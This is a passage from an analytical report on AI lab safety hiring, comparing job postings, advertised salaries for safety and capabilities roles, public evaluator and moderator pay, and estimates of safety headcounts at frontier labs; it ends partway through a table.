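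Indeed's parent company also reported that sponsored jobs on the site, which employers pay to promote, fell 33 percent in the last quarter of 2022 (TheWrap, *Hiring Platform Indeed Lays Off 2,200 Employees Amid Job Postings Drop*, 2023). That could explain part of the fall in trust-and-safety postings, but a 70 percent fall is too large for this to be the only cause.

Indeed doesn't seem to have published an update, so it is unclear whether these postings ever recovered. In the closest recent series, Indeed Hiring Lab (2025), the company's research arm, searched AI-related postings in 22 countries for a different set of phrases, including "responsible AI", "AI ethics", "AI governance" and "AI safety". The average share containing one of them rose from almost nothing in 2019 to 0.9 percent in 2025, and the share in the United States was 1 percent. Indeed Hiring Lab also found 134 percent more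 postings that mentioned AI at the end of 2025 than in February 2020, while postings of all kinds were up only 6 percent.

Demand for people who can talk about responsible AI grew during a poor period for technology workers. Indeed Hiring Lab's *2025 Q4 US Tech Labor Market Update* (2026) shows that software postings were flat over the year to January 2026, and that postings in other technology categories were still at least 30 percent below their pre-pandemic level.

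Few of these jobs resemble trust and safety, however. In the United States the phrases were most common in legal postings, at 3.5 percent, followed by banking and research at 2.3 percent each. The count can include a bank's lawyer who has to follow guidelines on AI but leaves out a content moderator whose posting never mentions AI. The share of postings that contain a phrase has no fixed relation to how much protection anyone provides, so there is no best level to compare it with. Indeed Hiring Lab, which describes AI risks as negative externalities, nonetheless remarks that companies are investing too little if the best level of responsible AI is above 1 percent.

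### Recruiting for misuse and safety research in 2026

In July 2026, Axios counted 32 openings at Anthropic for jobs preventing misuse. A company spokesperson said Anthropic regularly hires experts in sensitive fields to test its systems and strengthen its defences before it releases a model. In these jobs, knowledge of biology or explosives and an ability to think like someone trying to avoid detection matter more than programming.

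Several of the openings were only days old when Axios published its article on 15 July. On 10 July, Anthropic had advertised the cyber-harm analyst job described earlier, along with *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Integrity & Authenticity* (2026) and *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026). *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Access Controls & Identity* (2026) followed on 13 July. A count made two weeks earlier would probably have been lower. Axios's count of 32 looks like rapid growth from the 14 openings in the Safeguards department in March, though Axios may have included jobs in other departments. Anthropic continued recruiting after the article, posting *Senior Safeguards Policy Lead, Cyber Harms* (2026), a job in Washington, on 20 August.

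The child-safety job shows that one opening can be part of a much larger operation. The analyst manages the daily review of sexual material involving children, trains the "review partners" who look at most of it, checks their accuracy, and coordinates reports to outside bodies. Anthropic requires experience in trust and safety or content moderation, including direct exposure to this kind of material. There may be many reviewers for this one analyst, but their jobs don't appear on Anthropic's job board if another company employs them.

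OpenAI seeks people with different backgrounds for its safety jobs. For its agent-safety team, it wants strong research engineers who can train and evaluate its most capable models, search real incidents for failures, and turn those failures into training material, but it doesn't require a background in safety. It does ask for experience in safety research for a senior oversight job, which involves setting research directions and building models that monitor other models for misuse and misalignment. Its *User Safety & Risk Operations Analyst, Global Response* job in Dublin is for experienced trust-and-safety analysts and is in the customer-support organisation. Axios also found an opening at OpenAI for a researcher on biological and chemical risks.

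When OpenAI hires newcomers to safety work, it can draw on the same people who might otherwise make its models more capable, so a shortage of safety specialists is less of an obstacle to hiring. OpenAI could also enlarge a safety team by transferring its own engineers, without advertising any jobs.

Labs are also recruiting people to protect themselves. In a later Huxiu article, 苗 cites figures from the recruitment-data company Revelio Labs on jobs dealing with insider threats, such as employees or suppliers who might leak secrets. Anthropic had 9 such openings in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026, and OpenAI went from 9 to 22 in 2026. The theft of a powerful model could harm the public, but these jobs are mainly meant to protect the company, so they are not protective work in the sense used here. They are still a useful comparison, because a lab bears much of the loss when someone steals its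 secrets. By the externality argument, it should therefore staff this work more readily than work that protects strangers. This prediction is untested because no comparable yearly series exists for misuse prevention.

### What a posting can and cannot show

Denain and Hutcheson warn that a single advertisement may lead to one hire, ten hires or none. In March, for example, Anthropic listed the sales job "Enterprise Account Executive, Industries" four times, once each for Bangalore, Munich, Paris and its American offices. A single advertisement for a "Forward Deployed Engineer", who works directly with customers, covered eight American cities. Neither the number of advertisements nor the number of cities shows how many people Anthropic wanted to hire.

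Some advertisements may not be for a definite vacancy. In March, Anthropic's job board had four research listings marked "expression of interest", for interpretability, honesty, model evaluations and alignment. All four are among the 37 protective openings counted above, and without them the protective share would be 8 percent.

Job boards also overrepresent jobs that take longer to fill. Suppose a lab advertises 60 sales jobs a year and fills each in two months, and advertises 20 safety jobs and fills each in six. On an average day its board shows ten of each, although it hires three times as many salespeople. Safety jobs that need rare expertise may well stay open longer, in which case a job board overstates their share of hiring. Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025) first appeared on 9 October 2025 and was still open on 21 August 2026. Anthropic may have hired several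 people in turn through that posting, or it may have struggled to find anyone.

Turnover can make job postings look like growth. A team of 100 that loses and replaces 20 people a year will advertise 20 jobs without growing, while a team of 20 that expands to 35 and loses nobody will advertise only 15. A "Red Team Engineer, Safeguards" opening was on Anthropic's job board in March and gone later that spring. On 10 July the company posted *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) as a new advertisement. It may have wanted a second engineer, lost the first, or never hired one. An opening can instead be for a team that is still forming. Anthropic described Safeguards Labs as a new team when it advertised *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs*.

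Searches by job title, like the one behind Indeed's 70 percent, can miss jobs because employers rename them. The Safeguards job that stayed open for ten months was earlier called *Machine Learning Engineer, Safeguards*, under the same advertisement number. OpenAI's Dublin analysts do trust-and-safety work, but a search for "trust and safety" in titles would miss them. If platforms replaced that phrase with words such as "integrity" or "user safety" in 2022, some of the fall on Indeed came from renaming. Title searches can also include too many jobs. The title of Anthropic's *Communications Manager, Safeguards* suggests protective work, but the job is to explain the company's safeguards to policymakers, journalists and the public.

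Postings can serve as publicity, since they cost little and journalists read them. In *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, Constantin (2026) wrote that Anthropic's advertisements "read like a threat assessment" and treated the salaries as proof that the company meant its warnings. The Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the blunt job titles name the exact harm because this helps attract the right candidates. That is plausible, since a specialist in radiological weapons is unlikely to search for "enforcement analyst", but the same title can also bring publicity. Indeed Hiring Lab found no more mentions of responsible AI in countries with stricter AI laws, and suggested that some companies use such language as part of their brand.

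A lack of postings is equally hard to interpret. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* offers three explanations for OpenAI's few research openings: its teams were full, it was hiring through private channels, or it had turned from research to products. The post favours the last because OpenAI had 31 openings for product engineers. But labs can also gain researchers without advertising, by buying start-ups or moving staff between teams.

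## What advertised and reported pay shows

Anthropic and OpenAI publish salary ranges in their American job advertisements, so outsiders can compare what a lab offers for capabilities and safety jobs at about the same time. The ranges exclude equity, which can be worth more than the salary, and don't show where in them a new employee will start. Their midpoints are useful for comparing advertisements but are not estimates of typical pay.

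### Research jobs at Anthropic

In January 2026, Anthropic advertised $340,000 to $425,000 a year for the pre-training job described earlier and $315,000 to $340,000 for alignment science. The pre-training midpoint was $382,500, about 17 percent higher than the alignment midpoint of $327,500. By March, Anthropic had raised the alignment range to $350,000 to $500,000. That spring, the job site Built In republished Anthropic's listing for *Research Engineer, Pretraining*, which offered $350,000 to $850,000. The difference between the midpoints had grown to 41 percent.

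In January, Anthropic's lowest pre-training salary was $25,000 above its lowest alignment salary, and by spring the two were equal. Over the same period, the highest pre-training salary went from $85,000 to $350,000 above the highest alignment salary. Anthropic was apparently prepared to pay far more for some pre-training engineers, but not all.

The race models predict such a gap, but a pay range can also widen when an advertisement starts to cover more levels of seniority. In April 2024, Anthropic advertised *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* at $280,000 to $600,000. The midpoint, $440,000, is slightly higher than the March 2026 midpoint. Anthropic is unlikely to have cut alignment pay while labs were competing so hard for researchers, so it probably changed which levels the advertisement covered. It may also have changed the levels covered by its pre-training advertisement in 2026.

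Anthropic also changed its wording in early 2026, from "expected base compensation" to "annual compensation range". If the new ranges include bonuses, part of the increase isn't a raise. A job listing in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, suggests that they don't include bonuses. In January, Anthropic's listing for an interpretability research engineer offered $315,000 to $560,000 in base pay. The 7 March version, *Research Engineer, Interpretability* (2026), gave the same range under the new wording.

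In January, the pay range for interpretability had a higher midpoint than the one for pre-training, and several safety jobs had exactly the same range as a capabilities job. The alignment range matched that of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Biology & Life Sciences*, a capabilities job for which Anthropic wanted more than eight years in machine learning and more than five in life-sciences research. It specified no number of years for alignment science. The interpretability range matched the one in Anthropic's earlier advertisement for *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling*. In March, alignment science had the same range as Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* (2026), which covers both the abilities and the safety of finished Claude models. Anthropic had already used that range in January for an engineer to train reward models. Anthropic therefore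 seems to assign safety and capabilities jobs to the same few standard pay bands.

The highest pay bands, however, contain only capabilities jobs. In January, Anthropic advertised $500,000 to $850,000 for *Research Engineer, Universes*, a job building the simulated settings in which models learn long, difficult tasks. The lowest salary for that job was $160,000 above the highest for alignment science. By May, the pay range for the pretraining-scaling job had also risen, to $350,000 to $850,000, according to the job site Simplify's copy of Anthropic's *Research Engineer* listing.

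| Anthropic job | Purpose | Date | Posted range | Midpoint | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Capabilities | January 2026 | $340,000–$425,000 | $382,500 | Anthropic |
| Pre-training | Capabilities | Spring 2026 | $350,000–$850,000 | $600,000 | Anthropic, via Built In |
| Pretraining scaling | Capabilities | Earlier advertisement | $315,000–$560,000 | $437,500 | Anthropic, via a job board |
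| Pretraining scaling | Capabilities | May 2026 | $350,000–$850,000 | $600,000 | Anthropic, via Simplify |
| Training environments | Capabilities | January 2026 | $500,000–$850,000 | $675,000 | Anthropic |
| Biology | Capabilities | January 2026 | $315,000–$340,000 | $327,500 | Anthropic |
| Reward models | Both | January 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 | $425,000 | Anthropic |
| Post-training | Both | March 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 | $425,000 | Anthropic, via a job board |
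| Alignment science | Safety | April 2024 | $280,000–$600,000 | $440,000 | Anthropic, via a job board |
| Alignment science | Safety | January 2026 | $315,000–$340,000 | $327,500 | Anthropic |
| Alignment science | Safety | March 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 | $425,000 | Anthropic |
| Interpretability | Safety | January 2026 | $315,000–$560,000 | $437,500 | Anthropic |
| Interpretability | Safety | March 2026 | $315,000–$560,000 | $437,500 | Anthropic, via a job board |

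These jobs differ in more than their purpose. The pretraining-scaling engineer works in the office five days a week and may have to fix problems on evenings and weekends during a launch. Pre-training candidates need an advanced degree, while alignment candidates don't. Experience of very large training runs is also scarce, since few organisations carry them out. Some alignment researchers may also accept lower pay for the freedom to publish. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites studies in which industry research jobs that allow publication pay roughly 20 percent less than comparable jobs that prohibit it.

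### Research jobs at OpenAI

The difference between safety and capabilities pay is smaller at OpenAI. In November 2026, OpenAI advertised $295,000 to $500,000 for *Researcher, Alignment*. It advertised $295,000 to $445,000 for *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning*, a job on the team that developed its reasoning models, and $300,000 to $600,000 for *Researcher, Training*, a job improving the design of its main models. The midpoint for alignment was 7 percent above the midpoint for reasoning and 12 percent below the midpoint for model design.

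OpenAI seems to have a standard pay band of $295,000 to $445,000. In 2026, it offered that range for pretraining safety, misalignment research, and a capabilities job, *Researcher, Agent Post-Training*. In October 2025, it had offered $310,000 to $460,000 for pretraining safety, and a capabilities job from about the same time, *Researcher, Synthetic RL*, had the same range. The band may have dropped by $15,000, but if so, it probably dropped for both safety and capabilities jobs.

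Equal pay for safety and capabilities staff makes sense when the same people could do either job. For pretraining safety work, OpenAI wants people with experience developing or scaling the architectures of pre-trained models, which would also qualify them to work on capabilities.

A few jobs fall well outside the standard pay band. OpenAI's Foundations group, which works on long-term ideas for future models, offered $445,000 to $555,000 in two advertisements, one for a researcher on pre-training data (*RE/RS, Data Understanding*) and one for a search specialist with experience of leading teams (*RE / RS*). Among safety jobs, the agent-safety researcher had the highest minimum, at $380,000. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026) started at only $250,000, as did its *Researcher, Context* (2026), a capabilities job with a maximum of $380,000.

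| OpenAI job | Purpose | Date | Posted range | Midpoint | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Capabilities | May 2026 | $445,000–$555,000 | $500,000 | OpenAI, via a job board |
| Search | Capabilities | June 2026 | $445,000–$555,000 | $500,000 | OpenAI |
| Model design | Capabilities | November 2026 | $300,000–$600,000 | $450,000 | OpenAI |
| Reasoning | Capabilities | November 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 | $370,000 | OpenAI |
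| Agent post-training | Capabilities | April 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 | $370,000 | OpenAI, via a job board |
| Agent context | Capabilities | May 2026 | $250,000–$380,000 | $315,000 | OpenAI, via a job board |
| Agent safety | Safety | September 2026 | $380,000–$500,000 | $440,000 | OpenAI |
| Alignment | Safety | November 2026 | $295,000–$500,000 | $397,500 | OpenAI |
| Pretraining safety | Safety | June 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 | $370,000 | OpenAI |
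| Misalignment | Safety | June 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 | $370,000 | OpenAI |
| Alignment oversight | Safety | May 2026 | $250,000–$445,000 | $347,500 | OpenAI, via a job board |

The midpoints of the advertised salary ranges average $417,500 for the six capabilities jobs and $385,000, or 8 percent less, for the five safety jobs. Without the two Foundations jobs, the capabilities average falls to about $376,000, below the safety average. Eleven advertisements are too few to establish a small difference in either direction, but they make a large, general salary penalty for safety research at OpenAI unlikely.

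### Analysts and researchers

Across three Anthropic listings for safeguards analysts, the midpoint of the advertised pay range rose by 66 percent in little more than a year, from $185,000 to $307,500. In June 2025, the *Safeguards Analyst, User Well-being* role offered $170,000 to $200,000. In spring 2026, the human-exploitation analyst role described earlier offered $245,000 to $285,000. That summer, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed an enforcement analyst role for violence and extremism at $285,000 to $330,000.

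Seniority may explain part of the rise. The 2025 advertisement listed relevant experience without specifying how much, while the human-exploitation job required at least three years and added on-call duty. But the core work was the same in both. Anthropic also advertised more safeguards jobs over the course of 2026, so if those advertisements led to hires, its demand for this kind of work had grown.

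Analysts still earn much less than researchers. The latest analyst range tops out at $330,000, below the $350,000 starting point for alignment science and pre-training in spring 2026. That spring, the midpoint for alignment science was 60 percent higher than for the human-exploitation analyst. That gap is larger than the 41 percent gap between pre-training and alignment, even though alignment researchers and safeguards analysts both do protective work.

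Skills probably explain most of the pay gap between alignment researchers and analysts. An alignment researcher could also work for a capabilities team at any frontier lab, while Anthropic looks for analysts at online platforms, charities and hotlines, few of which can match a lab's salaries.

### Why averages mislead

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the latest advertised pay ranges for pre-training jobs have higher midpoints than those for alignment jobs. Averages from the job board AIDevBoard seem to contradict this. In November 2026, alignment and safety jobs on the board averaged $368,000, compared with $308,000 for pre-training, according to a salary guide from a recruiting-software company (Noon, 2026). Noon attributes the high pay to the small number of alignment experts.

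Alignment jobs can pay more on average than pre-training jobs, even if each employer pays less for alignment, when alignment jobs are concentrated at the richest employers. Suppose a wealthy lab pays $400,000 for alignment and $450,000 for pre-training, while an ordinary company pays $200,000 and $250,000. If the lab posts 80 percent of the alignment jobs but only 30 percent of the pre-training jobs, and the company posts the rest, alignment pay averages $360,000 and pre-training pay $310,000, although each employer pays $50,000 less for alignment.

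Noon doesn't break the averages down by employer, but its other figures fit this explanation. The median pre-training job paid $262,000, which is less than the lowest salary in any of the Anthropic and OpenAI pre-training ranges above, so at least half of the pre-training jobs on the board probably came from employers that pay less than these two labs. The median alignment and safety job paid $362,000, which is well within the labs' ranges. A quarter of the alignment and safety jobs paid at least $425,000, which is the midpoint of Anthropic's range for alignment science.

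*Anthropic AI Safety Salaries*, from a second job board, Inference Jobs, gives an average range of $313,000 to $420,900 for Anthropic's safety jobs. The midpoint is about $367,000, almost the same as AIDevBoard's average for all alignment and safety jobs. The match could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if Anthropic posted a large share of the jobs in AIDevBoard's average. Inference Jobs had only one similar company to compare Anthropic with.

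AIDevBoard's category may also be too broad. It contained 346 jobs with published pay, while the May 2026 count described earlier included only about 130 protective openings at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined. Anthropic begins every advertisement by saying that it wants AI to be "safe and beneficial", so a keyword search could count many of its other well-paid jobs as safety work. The pre-training average rests on only 84 jobs, so the removal of a few high-paying ones could explain its fall from about $329,000 to $308,000 between September and November.

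Comparing teams within one company avoids the problem that some employers can pay more than others. *OpenAI salary data reveals new strategic focus on AI Safety and Security*, by Thinknum, a company that sells data to investors, covers 451 OpenAI job openings. The average advertised salary was $398,077 for Safety Systems, $407,500 for security and $507,500 for a team exploring new products. Thinknum concludes that OpenAI pays a premium for safety, but a team made up mostly of researchers will have a higher average than one with many salespeople or administrators, whatever its purpose. Thinknum gives no average for the teams that train OpenAI's models, which would be the fairer comparison.

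### Shares and very large offers

Salary makes up less than half of what many lab employees earn. OpenAI's share-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). This average is more than three times the salary midpoint for OpenAI's model-design job. It covers everyone from sales staff to executives, and a small number of very large grants may account for much of it.

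Researchers with equal salaries could therefore receive very unequal total pay. If a safety researcher and a capabilities researcher both earn $370,000, but the first also receives $1 million in shares and the second $2 million, the second earns 73 percent more in total. OpenAI advertises "generous equity" for both kinds of work without giving an amount. Neither lab publishes share grants by team, so the finding that safety researchers earn about as much as many of their capabilities colleagues applies only to salaries.

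The highest pay goes to a handful of people. Sanders and Schneier describe a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to one researcher, who had co-founded a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers. At $62.5 million a year, the offer would cover the salaries of about 147 alignment researchers at Anthropic's March midpoint. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million, though Meta was a rival trying to hire his staff. According to Fortune, fewer than 1,000 people can build the most advanced language models.

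Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that most frontier-lab researchers earn around $1 million a year in total pay and that the biggest stars earn more than $30 million. These rough figures are based on pay reported to the website Levels.fyi for mid-level OpenAI researchers and on news reports for the stars. Epoch AI explains the gap with the economist Sherwin Rosen's "superstar effect", in which small differences in ability can produce huge differences in pay when one person's work reaches a very large market and several slightly weaker people can't replace that person.

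Both conditions apply to leading AI researchers. One improvement to a model can reach hundreds of millions of users, and labs have too little computing power to test every idea. In Epoch AI's example, a lab can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher learns something from two of them, and a star learns something from three. Hiring several very good researchers instead of the star doesn't help much, because they tend to learn from the same two experiments. If the third result could decide a race for an enormous prize, the lab will pay far more than 50 percent extra for the star. Epoch AI adds that top researchers know valuable trade secrets and often manage teams, and that nobody has a good way to measure how much better they are.

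A star safety researcher might also protect hundreds of millions of people by doing work that several lesser researchers might not be able to do together. But if most of the prevented harm would have fallen on outsiders, that researcher could attract much lower bids than a capabilities star of equal value to society. The superstar effect therefore magnifies the externality problem among the highest-paid researchers, while leaving ordinary researchers' salaries close together.

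### Public evaluators and outsourced moderators

Governments also employ people to test AI models, at much lower pay. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compares base salaries at the European Union's AI Office, which enforces EU rules on the most capable models, and the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government. The comparison also includes METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI agents can do, and the European offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google.

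| Employer | Senior technical jobs | Policy jobs |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–$175,000 | $49,000–$74,000 |
| METR | $200,000–$340,000 | Not given |
| AI companies' European offices | $241,000–$422,000 | $199,000–$290,000 |

For technical jobs, midpoint pay at the companies is about four times that at the AI Office and more than twice that at the British institute. Some technical jobs at the companies pay over $724,000. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the public salaries come from official pay scales and advertisements, while the company figures come from what people reported to Glassdoor and Levels.fyi. The gap in total pay is probably wider, since the comparison leaves out shares.

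The British institute pays its technical staff more than twice as much as its policy staff, while the AI Office has the same range for both. The AI Office must follow the European Commission's general pay grades, which make it hard to offer more for scarce skills. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that pay is a major barrier to recruiting people who can check the companies' work. The low salaries are a poor measure of how much harm a public evaluator prevents, because neither government sets pay by bidding against the labs.

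Outsourced moderators earn far less than any of these groups. In 2019, Casey Newton reported in *The Verge* that Facebook moderators employed by the contractor Cognizant in Arizona earned $28,800 a year, while the median Facebook employee earned $240,000 including bonuses and shares. Even allowing for inflation, Anthropic's 2025 safeguards analysts earned several times as much as the Arizona moderators. Both jobs involve viewing disturbing material, but the analysts also design the system that others use to review it.

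The lowest reported wages went to Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text for OpenAI. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in January 2023 that they took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour from their employer, Sama, or at most $4,000 for 2,000 hours of work. OpenAI's contracts set a price of $12.50 an hour, or $25,000 for the same hours, and the difference went to Sama's other costs and any profit. A lab can therefore pay far more for protection than the workers receive. But even $25,000 is about a seventh of what Anthropic offered a safeguards analyst in 2025, so labs have a strong financial reason to employ a few analysts and buy routine reviewing from contractors.

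## How many people work on safety at AI labs

Labs advertise vacancies and salaries, but they seldom reveal how many people already work on safety. The main public estimate comes from a Bloomberg column of March 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, in which Olson (2026) wrote that the people working to make AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees, so safety staff made up about 3.4 percent.

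### Olson's count

Olson called the figure "a rough estimate". Mentat says that the counting method is undisclosed and that the count does not define "safety". The 373 may include alignment researchers, policy staff and enforcement analysts, or only some of them.

Safety staffing differs greatly between the four companies. Mentat puts the number of safety staff at about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Former xAI employees have also described a lack of safety work there. One said, in a Verge report relayed by The Decoder, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company." According to that person, Elon Musk saw safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model. These former employees are anonymous and may have a grudge, but a team of three could hardly both review flagged accounts and test new models.

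OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a blog post critical of the labs. OpenAI's 200 safety staff would be 4.4 percent of the company. The other three labs would have about 173 safety staff among at least 6,500 employees, or at most 2.7 percent. These figures don't show that OpenAI has a larger share of safety staff than Anthropic, because many of the 6,500 work at Google DeepMind and nobody outside the labs knows how the remaining 170 safety staff are split between Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

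Even Anthropic's total headcount that spring is uncertain. Olson (2026) put it at roughly 2,000 in February, while Intelligibberish put it at about 1,500 a month later. If Anthropic had 85 safety staff, half of the 170, they would be 4.3 percent of the higher total and 5.7 percent of the lower one.

In the same month as Olson's count, 37 of the 409 openings on Anthropic's job board, about 9 percent, were protective. Both figures can be right, because hiring changes the makeup of a company's staff only slowly. If Anthropic had 2,000 employees, 85 of them in safety, and hired one person for each opening, the safety share would rise from 4.3 to 5.1 percent. The job-board count also included enforcement work that Olson may have left out.

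### What the labs have disclosed

OpenAI's figure has some support from inside the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, also said that about 200 people work on safety there, as reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Kolter listed the teams:

- Safety Systems works on guardrails and evaluations.
- Preparedness handles OpenAI's framework for severe risks.
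- Alignment helps train models to act on human values.
- Model Policy writes the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave.
- Other teams carry out investigations.

The 200 therefore cover much of what counts as protective work here, including some that requires no machine-learning research.

OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, according to Intelligibberish, with the new hires going into product development, engineering, research and sales. To keep safety staff at 4.4 percent of employees, OpenAI would need about 356 by then, 156 more than in the spring. If it added none, the share would fall to 2.5 percent. Some of the new researchers could work on safety.

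Later counts will be harder to compare with the 200. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president in July 2026, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. In a merged department, someone who spends half the week on a model's reasoning and half on its honesty could count as a safety researcher, a capabilities researcher or half of each. The merger might also bring more researchers into contact with safety problems, in which case a fall in dedicated staff would overstate any loss of effort.

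Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October as it prepared to sell shares to the public, describes the company's structure as consistent with a "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports from the filing that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. These figures cover the whole company and are not broken down into safety, research and sales staff.

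Estimates of the safety share go out of date quickly. *Anthropic*, an organisation chart published by The Information (Palazzolo, 2026), put the company's workforce at around 3,000 in May 2026. The same 85 safety staff would have been 2.8 percent of the workforce then and 1.6 percent of a total of 5,300 at the end of September.

Anthropic almost certainly has more than 85 safety staff. It told Axios in July that it employed hundreds of people dedicated to safety, which must mean at least 200. That is more than the total remaining for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined in Olson's count. Either Anthropic hired many safety staff between March and July or it used a broader definition than Olson did. At 5,300 employees, "hundreds" could mean a share close to Olson's average (200 people, or 3.8 percent) or almost three times that average (500 people, or 9.4 percent).

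The race models predict that safety teams will grow more slowly than capabilities teams. To test this, outsiders would need at least two counts of both groups at the same lab, made with the same definitions. Anthropic's total staff grew 5.6-fold in 21 months, so a safety team of 50 at the end of 2024 would have needed about 280 people in September 2026 to keep its share. Anthropic's safety team may have grown faster or slower than that. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear to have published no safety headcount, and OpenAI's figure of 200 has no earlier count to compare it with.

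### Counting researchers and publications

A much narrower count gives far lower numbers for the labs. In September 2025, a contributor to an online effective altruism forum estimated that the whole AI safety field, including universities, charities and government bodies, had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and 500 in other work such as governance and advocacy. (Two people working half-time make one full-time equivalent.) In 2022, the same contributor had estimated 300 and 100.

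The underlying list of technical organisations includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. It also includes 50 at the UK AI Security Institute and 31 at METR. The 90 people at the four companies are about a seventh of the technical researchers on the list, which would mean that most technical safety research happens outside the companies that build the models.

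Readers questioned the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind in particular. The contributor said the estimates for labs came partly from judging how many people their research agendas and publications required. Only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability counted. The contributor conceded that the numbers could be too low, because the labs had grown quickly and many employees might work on safety some of the time. Another reader argued that the exercise really measured how many people work at organisations known for AI safety. It would miss university researchers working on the same problems under another name, and it would include some employees of safety organisations who do other work.

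Hiring alone cannot explain the gap for OpenAI between the 15 researchers in this estimate and Kolter's 200 safety staff. Kolter's total includes people who build guardrails, write policy and investigate abuse. An estimate based on publications would miss most of them, as well as any researcher whose results OpenAI did not publish. Replacing the contributor's figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with Olson's 373 raises the labs' share of the field's total from about a seventh to about two fifths, although this mixes a narrow definition for outside organisations with a broader one for labs.

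A curve fitted to the list's figures since 2010 also suggests that the number of technical safety staff has grown by 21 percent a year. Anthropic's workforce has recently grown about 2.7-fold a year. If its safety team had grown only as fast as the field, the team's share of the company would have fallen by more than half within a year. A lab can avoid that by hiring from other safety organisations or, as OpenAI does for some jobs, hiring engineers with no background in safety.

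Another approach is to measure the share of a lab's published research that concerns safety. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016 and the Anthropic posts to 2021, while the DeepMind index starts in 2023. A language model estimated from the titles alone the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how its safety share changed over time.

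The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly fell at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it equal to OpenAI. But the companies' 90 percent confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, so the data don't show which lab published the largest share.

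The intervals are wide because the labs publish little. Anthropic published 86 posts over five years, or about 17 a year. If half of a year's posts were about safety, a simple 90 percent interval for that year would run from roughly 30 to 70 percent. For OpenAI, with about six posts a year, it would run from about 16 to 84 percent. Finke's curves also use data from neighbouring years, which narrows the intervals, but only if the true share changes gradually.

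Finke said the analysis accurately measures something with a "dubious" connection to what matters. It counts a short blog post the same as a year-long project, and a paper in DeepMind's index is a different kind of publication from a post on a company's website. One reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many safety articles on a separate alignment site that the analysis didn't cover. Another noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share.

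The most serious objection is that labs publish safety research much more readily than research that would help a rival build a better model. Suppose a lab has 100 safety projects and 400 capabilities projects. It publishes half of the safety projects but only 5 percent of the others, which yields 50 safety papers and 20 capabilities papers. Safety appears to be 71 percent of the lab's research when it is 20 percent. If the marketing department then writes about 60 more of the capabilities projects, the apparent safety share falls to 38 percent, even though the lab's staffing has not changed. Finke considered a similar explanation for Anthropic's decline, that the company may have had more to announce about products such as its coding tool.

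### How definitions change the share

Olson's figure of 3.4 percent is safety staff as a share of everyone at the four labs, including salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. Critics who worry about the balance between safety and capabilities may prefer to compare safety staff with researchers. If we assume that a fifth of the workforce did research, the four labs would have about 2,200 researchers, and the 373 safety staff would be equal to 17 percent of that number.

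Researchers may make up less than a fifth of the workforce. In early 2026, research accounted for only 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI, though Google DeepMind probably has a larger proportion of researchers. If research were a tenth of the workforce, the 373 people would equal 34 percent of the research staff. These percentages assume that all 373 are researchers, which is unlikely given the teams that Kolter listed. If only half of them are, safety researchers make up 8.5 percent of a research staff of 2,200.

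Broadening the definition of safety changes the result again. Suppose that Olson left out 300 safeguards staff who review accounts and build detectors, and another 300 who protect the labs' own systems from intruders. Adding the first group would raise the safety share of all staff to 6.1 percent, and adding both would raise it to 8.8 percent. If the labs also used 2,000 contract reviewers, including them would raise it to 23 percent. Social media companies often include contracted moderators in their totals, so their figures aren't comparable with Olson's.

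| Who counts as safety staff | Number | Compared with | Share |
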